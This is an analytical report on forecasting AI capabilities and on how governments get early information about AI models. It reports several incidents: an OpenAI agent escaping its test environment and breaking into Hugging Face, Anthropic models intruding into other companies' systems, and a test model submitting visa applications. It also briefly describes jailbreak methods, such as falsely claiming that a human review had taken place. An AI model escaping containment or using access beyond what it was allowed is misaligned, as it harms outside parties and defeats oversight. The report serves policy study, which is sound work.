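Forecasting how much data people will use is a different task from identifying the technologies they will use. Ofcom has published research on emerging technologies since the mid-2000s. Its *Technology Futures* report (January 2021) describes what might change communications in the coming years, based on suggestions Ofcom invited and interviews with leading engineers and scientists. The FCC relies on its Technological Advisory Council, a panel drawn largely from industry that has met since the late 1990s.

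Neither body appears to have published a formal score of its picks. Some well-known ones are old enough to check:

| Pick | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology that the FCC allowed in 2002 and Ofcom in 2007 | Failed as a replacement for cables; phones adopted it from 2019 to locate nearby objects |
| "White space", the unused gaps between television channels, which the FCC opened in 2008 and Ofcom in 2015 | Very little commercial use |
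| Closing the traditional telephone network, for which the Council suggested a target of 2018 in 2011 | Tens of millions of American lines were still in service in 2018 |
| Broadband from low-orbit satellites, in *Technology Futures* | Millions of customers within five years |
| Communication through touch, in *Technology Futures* | No mass market so far |

These few prominent cases are not enough to calculate a hit rate, but they suggest that regulators are decent at noticing new technologies and poor at judging when they will succeed and what they will be used for. Ultra-wideband succeeded about 17 years after the FCC approved it, in a role that was not its main attraction at the time of approval. The best pick had the shortest lead time, because the satellite operator Starlink was already serving test customers when Ofcom published it.

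### What trial licences reveal

Companies that want to test radio equipment usually need permission, which gives telecom regulators a form of early contact with them that few other regulators have. Ofcom issues innovation and trial licences, and the FCC issues experimental ones. An applicant has to state which frequencies it will use, where and at what power, but doesn't have to say what product it has in mind or when it will launch.

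The American applications are largely public, so the regulator has only a small advantage over an attentive journalist. Apple applied in 2017 to test very high frequencies meant for 5G and released its first phone that used them in 2020. SpaceX applied in 2015 to test satellites for internet service, launched the first two in 2018 and had test customers in 2020. These filings came three to five years before the products reached customers. Google also tested internet service from drones and balloons, but abandoned both. A trial licence is good evidence that a company is serious enough to spend money on a technology, but weak evidence that the technology will reach the market.

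Trials can also be designed around the wrong question. Ofcom ran a pilot of white-space devices with about twenty organisations from 2013, mainly to find out whether the devices could avoid interfering with television and wireless microphones. They could, and Ofcom made rules for them. The pilot did not establish whether enough people would want to buy the devices.

### 5G and aircraft altimeters

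In January 2022, several international airlines cancelled flights to the United States because a new 5G service was about to start near airports. The authorities had known about the problem for more than two years.

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground, and pilots depend on it to land in poor visibility. Altimeters use 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. The FCC planned to license 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz for 5G, which left a gap of 220 megahertz. The danger was that some altimeters, many of them old designs, could not shut out strong signals from outside their own band. The FCC's advisory council had described this weakness in receivers generally in 2013, when it proposed that regulators set limits on the interference a receiver should be able to tolerate.

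In October 2019 an aviation research institute in Texas gave the FCC early test results that showed some altimeters failing. The FCC approved the plan in February 2020. It judged that the gap was sufficient and that the tests did not show harmful interference was likely in realistic conditions. It also encouraged the aviation industry to study the matter further. In October 2020 RTCA, a body that develops aviation standards, warned of a major risk. In December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its parent department wrote to the agency that represents government users of spectrum to ask for a delay. That agency did not pass the letter on to the FCC, and the auction went ahead, raising $81 billion.

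The FAA issued restrictions on landings in December 2021, and AT&T and Verizon twice postponed their launch. They switched on the service on 19 January 2022 but left out many towers near airports. The FAA then cleared aircraft model by model, and the share of the American fleet that it allowed to land in low visibility rose from 45% to about 90% within two weeks. At the end of January, the FAA said that more precise data from the companies on the location of their transmitters had let it shrink the restricted areas. Airlines had fitted filters or new altimeters to most of the fleet by mid-2023.

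The launch came 27 months after the first tests, and refitting most of the fleet took about 18 months, so there was time to avoid the crisis if the work had started at once. Both sides knew about the conflict but disagreed about its effect, and each lacked data that the other held. The mobile companies complained that they could not see the detailed altimeter tests, and the FAA did not know exactly where the transmitters would be. Private information helped greatly once the companies shared it, on a narrow technical question, with an agency that had the power to act on it. The FCC and the FAA now face the same question again, because in 2025 Congress ordered the auction of at least 100 MHz of the gap itself.

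## How well AI capabilities have been forecast from public information

AI developers publish test results with nearly every new model, so outsiders can try to forecast later results from public information. Since 2022 several groups have made such forecasts with numbers and dates. These forecasts are the public baseline that a confidential briefing has to improve on to be of much use to a forecaster. Most of these outsiders underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests.

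### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, who had a proven record on other questions. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

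Four of those questions concerned AI test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
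| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the true outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups put every one below 50%. The four outcomes are hardly independent, because general improvement in language models raised scores on all of them. The table therefore shows something close to one big surprise, which was slightly smaller for the experts.

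The experts' lead disappeared over the full set of 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The institute also scored two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The questions favored these rules, though, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The rules' success doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad gold, because in 2022 there were hardly any AI olympiad results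 from which to draw a trend.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to identify whose long-term judgement to trust. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term judgements, so a government can't use accuracy scores to decide which experts to believe about the risks of the coming century.

### A panel that answers every few weeks

A single tournament gets out of date, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same people over three years. The second round ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered.

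One question from that round, which already has a result, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. Fourteen months after the round closed, an OpenAI model had solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) recounts that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the proof.

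The 60% was a reasonable forecast of whether it would happen, but the timing was wrong. Spread over the fifteen years to 2040, a 60% chance implies only about a 5 to 7% chance in the first fourteen months.

The median also hides a lot of disagreement. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The mathematics result supports the company heads' view, but it is one result, in a field where computers can check the answer.

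Most of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, so it can't be scored properly for some time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's eighth round repeated a question from 2025 to see how far opinions had moved, and asked for near-term forecasts of a measure of AI ability maintained by the evaluation group METR. Those near-term forecasts should be among the first that can be scored.

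### Extending a line

Instead of asking people, forecasters can plot past results and extend the curve. This requires a scale for comparing models from different years. Individual tests are poor scales because each one is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this with a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, so that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. For a mathematics index it built in this way, the formula is

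$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that took different tests are comparable as long as other models link those tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that set a record on release. Since September 2024 the line has risen by 14 points a year.

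Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026 and extended it to January 2027, with a range that should contain the next record model nine times out of ten. The rest of 2026 gives a small test:

| Date | Line | 90% range | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August | 164.5 | 161.2 to 169.9 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, from June) |
| September | about 166 | 162 to 172 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
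| 12 November | 168.0 | 164.5 to 174.1 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Progress stalled over the summer, returned to the line in September and then jumped to the top of the range, reaching 174 according to the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter. That is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it.

Some of that lead probably comes from changes in the scale. Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as results come in, so later scores are not quite comparable with the line. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November Epoch had GPT-6 Astra at 169. These revisions may account for two or three of Fable 5.2's six extra points.

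Even so, this is a respectable forecast. It predicted the general level of the best models to within about five months, with no inside information.

Extrapolating the index's trend would have been much less accurate two years earlier. The index was rising by only about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which the old trend would not have reached until 2029.

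Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at this break more formally, by asking which curve would have forecast best.

1. Take only the early results and fit eight curves to them, from a straight line to a hyperbola that shoots off to infinity.
2. Use each curve to predict the later results and record the errors, mainly over the following six months.
3. Add one more result to the early group and repeat.

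On three of the four measures tested, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning-model line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the rate precisely. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for, and only about a year of results came from before the break.

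Nobody outside the laboratories could have drawn the second line of the winning curve in the summer of 2024, because no released model was on it yet. The test shows that trend lines forecast well between breaks, but a forecaster using public data learns of a break only after it has happened. Epoch tested forecasts only up to twelve months ahead, so there is little evidence on whether the lines hold for longer.

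### METR's measure of task length

METR measures how long a task an AI system can finish. Skilled people do a set of software tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded as each task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, lists time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

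METR first estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its method in January 2026, the online post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025, the slower trend gives 18 hours by the end of 2026 and the faster one about 60.

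*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made in early 2026, of the AI time horizon at the end of that year. The forecaster started from the long-run trend, which implied a bit less than 20 hours, and raised the median to 24 in case growth had sped up. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with a horizon of around 12 hours, which on a logarithmic scale is more than halfway from five hours to 24, with most of the year still to go. The forecaster soon judged the estimate too low.

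The post that reported the faster trend also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once one of the training methods behind the trend took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

METR also has few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new version has 228 tasks, up from 170, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14. A measured horizon of 12 hours therefore depends on a few dozen tasks, and one of 60 hours would depend on hardly any. METR also does not measure every model, and some measurements come well after a model's release. It may therefore be impossible to score a forecast for the end of 2026 precisely, whichever trend was right.

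### From almost never to almost always

A steady trend can still produce a sudden change. Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics test, in July 2025. The best score then was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% at the start of 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, reached about 75% on a revised version, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space's account of the launch.

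The formula above explains why test scores move like this. If ability rises steadily, the score rises slowly while the questions are too hard, quickly through the middle of the range, and slowly again near 100%. If ability had risen steadily between a score of 5% in July 2025 and one of 97.6% in September 2026, the formula would give 79% in April and 91% in June, close to the real scores of 75% and 88%. It would also give 48% in January, when Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, though Opus 4.5 was not the strongest model at mathematics at the time. This curve was also drawn afterwards, using both the first and last scores. A forecaster in 2025 had only the first score and could not have known how steep the curve would be.

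The other case is more worrying for a government. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and sets AI agents to break into them. In April 2026 a model, Claude Mythos Preview, took over its small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got some extra starting access through a setup error.

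GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never beat the hardened test network. Lee reported that it scored 162 on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a gap of three or four months on the trend. A forecaster could therefore have predicted GPT-6 Astra's general ability almost exactly from the trend without foreseeing that it would beat the network every time. Nobody had published the index score a model would need to break into a hardened network.

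### What governments have published

Few official publications on AI contain forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The report presents five scenarios for 2030 as aids to planning. They differ in factors such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it.

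In the scenario "AI Disappoints", the best systems of 2030 have only just moved beyond the generative AI of 2023, and many businesses struggle to use them. Models can already prove Millennium problems, so the first part of the scenario has been ruled out years before 2030, though the second could still come true. The office never claimed that the scenario was likely, so this doesn't count against the office. But planners who gave all five scenarios equal attention in 2026 were partly preparing for a level of capability that the world had already passed.

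The *International AI Safety Report* is mainly a review of evidence, written for about thirty governments by an independent panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that progress over the coming months and years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The second edition, in February 2026, again left open whether progress to 2030 would stall, continue or speed up, so no outcome could contradict either edition's statement.

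The first edition projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would be training some models by the end of 2026 with roughly a hundred times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. This projection has a date and a quantity, but it concerns an input to training, not what the models can do. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, so anyone scoring the projection would have to rely on outside estimates.

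The AI Security Institute comes closest to forecasting capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The estimate describes past progress, but anyone can extend the trend. If it continued, models could complete tasks nearly three times as long after a year.

| Published statement | Can someone score it? |
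|---|---|
| Five scenarios for 2030 | No; each one claims only to be possible |
| Progress may be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | No; it covers every outcome |
| About 100 times the training computing power by the end of 2026, if trends continue | Partly; there is a date, but developers rarely release the data |
| Cyber task length doubles about every eight months | Yes, once someone extends it to a date |
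| 60% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 (expert panel) | Yes |

This caution is understandable, because an office that publishes a probability will sometimes look foolish. A wide range protects the office but leaves readers less informed. A minister who read all three official documents early in 2026 would have learned that cyber abilities were growing fast, but not how likely a model was to break into a hardened network by Christmas. The telecom regulators of the 2000s made traffic forecasts that were wrong by a factor of five, but they published numbers that they could later correct.

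### Effects are another matter

Forecasters have tended to be too optimistic about what technology does outside the laboratory. The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI scores also overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

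In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years software would read scans better than radiologists. Software now reads some scans very well, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road by the following year. Tesla opened a small service in one city in 2025. Both forecasts were right about the general direction of the technology but wrong about its effect. People remember them because they were so wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

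Epoch has tried to measure the gap between tests and work. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and marked the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newest models still did not meet the employee standard, even though two of them led Epoch's index. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but a forecaster who knew only that GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% on Tier 4 would have made a poor guess at its 65% on the office tasks.

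Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons for the gap. Test makers often set difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do, they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the tests. Epoch's earlier study of acceleration raised a similar doubt, since the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train on them automatically.

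In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) build a broader argument on the same observation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. If they are right, a government needs separate forecasts of what models can do and of what people will do with them, and a good record on the first is little evidence of skill at the second.

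Their argument fits work that passes through offices, hospitals and regulators, but it fits cyberattacks less well. A criminal with a capable model does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits, so the lag that makes forecasts of economic effects too high may be much shorter for such attacks.

The expert panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. If organisations are as slow to adopt AI as Kapoor and colleagues think, the actual share could fall well short, even if the models available then do well on tests.

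## What governments learn from AI developers before release

Outside forecasters learn what a new AI model can do when its developer publishes the results, but some government bodies find out earlier. A company may give officials a pre-deployment briefing, which is a confidential account of a model's abilities or the company's plans. It may provide the model for pre-deployment testing, so that officials can run their own experiments, or send a written risk report.

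The differences between briefings, testing and written reports matter for forecasting. Officials who only get a briefing depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Testers can check for themselves, but they learn only about the model they test. A written report is as selective as a briefing, but it leaves a dated record that people can later compare with events.

In early December 2026 the main channels were these:

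| Channel | What the government gets | When | Law or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A model to test, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Before release | Choice |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Access to models with strong cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Choice |
| US task force (planned system) | Warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | After the event | Choice so far |
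| UK AI Security Institute | A model to test | Before release, but the US now wants to go first | Choice |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Every three months by default; within 15 days of discovering an incident | Law |
| EU notification | Notice that a model needs a very large amount of computing power | Within two weeks of the company knowing | Law |
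| EU model report | The company's written safety case | By release | Law, through a voluntary code |

### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let it test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they had recently renegotiated.

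By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes supply a version with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. In earlier work on Anthropic's models, the centre found that people could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human review had already taken place or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

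That finding is a good reason to have testers, but it concerns one company's existing model. The number of assessments measures the centre's activity and doesn't show whether its staff can anticipate what the next model will do. They are well placed to try, though, because they have tested a series of models from competing companies.

The centre's future is less secure. It has no permanent legal basis, and in spring 2026 it lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials objected to the Anthropic connection.

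### Thirty days at most

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 opened another channel, which deals with cyber abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
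- help officials to choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models count, based on classified tests of their cyber ability.

The notice period shrank from 90 days to 30 while officials were drafting the order. In May, The Information reported a plan for companies to share models up to 90 days before public release. But in the draft quoted by Tech Policy Press, the 90 days came before release to other trusted partners, as the 30 days do in the signed order. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

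The notice period is counted back from the release to partners, who may have a model for weeks before the public does. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group in June and released them to everyone on 9 July. Officials who see a model 30 days before partners do could therefore have well over a month's notice of its public release. But 30 days is the maximum, and a company that gives two days' notice also meets the terms. The European Medicines Agency asks drug companies for about seven months' notice of an application.

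Agencies finished the framework in the summer, and the White House went through it with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

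Sources told Axios in September that companies still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Presumably this lets testers see something close to the finished product, but it leaves less time to act on what they find.

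The case for keeping the tests secret is much stronger than the case for hiding the procedure, since a developer that had seen the tests could train a model to do well, or badly, on them. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, conceded that the tests might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Secrecy may also shrink the programme, because firms may not opt in to a framework they have not seen, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported.

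How voluntary the arrangement is remains debatable. The order rules out any licensing requirement, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form". But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, which any developer deciding whether to cooperate will have noticed.

### Clayton's task force

In October Trump put a new task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026).

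The White House's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October 2026 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

One of the task force's leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). Each report would describe something that had already happened, so it would be an early warning, as the government calls it, only for other companies that might face the same problem. The task force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super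 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The task force also looks after a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December the companies agreed to set up safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold board reviews by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). None of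 these commitments requires a company to tell the government what its next model can do.

### Britain loses its place in the queue

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading developers' models before release since it opened in 2023. It relies entirely on the goodwill of those developers and the American government.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, said the United States wants to secure its own systems first. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to a set of American organisations.

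The institute still has some access. Its December tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra used versions with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers could not get, though OpenAI had already released both models by the time the results appeared. British officials can still learn a great deal from late access, since most misuse of a model would come after its release, but they can no longer count on hearing about a jump in ability before the model is on sale.

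### California's first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The confidential disclosures it requires go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

As passed in 2025, the law requires large developers to send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The requirement is unusual because the American and British testing arrangements are built around release, and a company may use a model in-house for months before selling it. The office could therefore receive a summary before any customer can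 use the model. However, the law covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so a developer could leave even an enormous improvement in a model's programming ability out of its summaries.

The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders can't judge them. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but it will cover incidents, not the risk summaries.

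In July, an OpenAI agent undergoing cybersecurity testing escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that the attacker was its own system. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. State law makes losing control of a model reportable in itself only if it causes death or injury.

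GovAI, a research centre, adds that the public learned of this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, companies and government testers, not from the legal reporting systems. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that even when a report is compulsory, state laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, is more hopeful. It treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also lists basic choices California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. So after a year, the law had produced documents,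 but the state was still working out how to use them.

### The EU's notice and model report

Of these channels, only the EU's AI Act can alert regulators before a model exists. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches $10^{25}$ computing operations in training, or after the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that models at this level pose systemic risk. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive months before release.

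The notice mainly covers the amount of computing power, which lets officials infer that a model will probably be strong. It doesn't have to include a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company gives the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the risks the company assessed and why it considers them acceptable. Most of the large American developers signed this part of the code, but Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way.

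Both duties concern models that a company intends for the EU market. A model offered only to American customers, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, may never be reported to Brussels. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, though GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent investigation.

### Mythos: an early warning and a late reaction

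In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. It did not make the model generally available, and launched Project Glasswing, a coalition of organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic said it had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The date of the first discussion is not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much lead time officials had.

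The warning was accurate. About three months later, the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face did in the real world what Anthropic had described. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times.

Coleman's chronology and other press reports give a fair idea of how officials responded:

| Date in 2026 | What officials did |
|---|---|
| Early May | Considered compulsory reviews before release, with Mythos as the reported cause; CAISI signed up three more developers |
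| 2 June | Trump signed the executive order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public model derived from it |
| June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group at first |
| 1 July | Let Fable 5 return worldwide, after Anthropic strengthened its filters and agreed to work with officials on security |

Mythos clearly changed how officials ranked the danger. Fortune (2026) observed in May that an administration that had criticised its predecessor's oversight of AI was now considering broadly similar policies. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so they must have expected other companies' models to cause the same concern.

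Officials were less prepared for what happened when a model of this kind went on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5 with extra safeguards shortly after Trump signed the order. The export controls came days later, reportedly because Amazon had told officials how a user could get around those safeguards. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for customers everywhere. The information that led to the most drastic step came from another company, after release, although officials had known about the underlying ability for at least two months.

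The effect of the private talks also cannot be separated from that of the public announcement. Everyone could read in April that the model found previously unknown flaws, and the May and June measures would make sense as a reaction to that news alone. The episode would be much better evidence on the value of briefings if officials had written down in March what they expected of the next models, then revised those expectations after talking to Anthropic.

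### A warning about cryptography

In the more recent case, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret, and told the American government. By 4 December the NSA was urging "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

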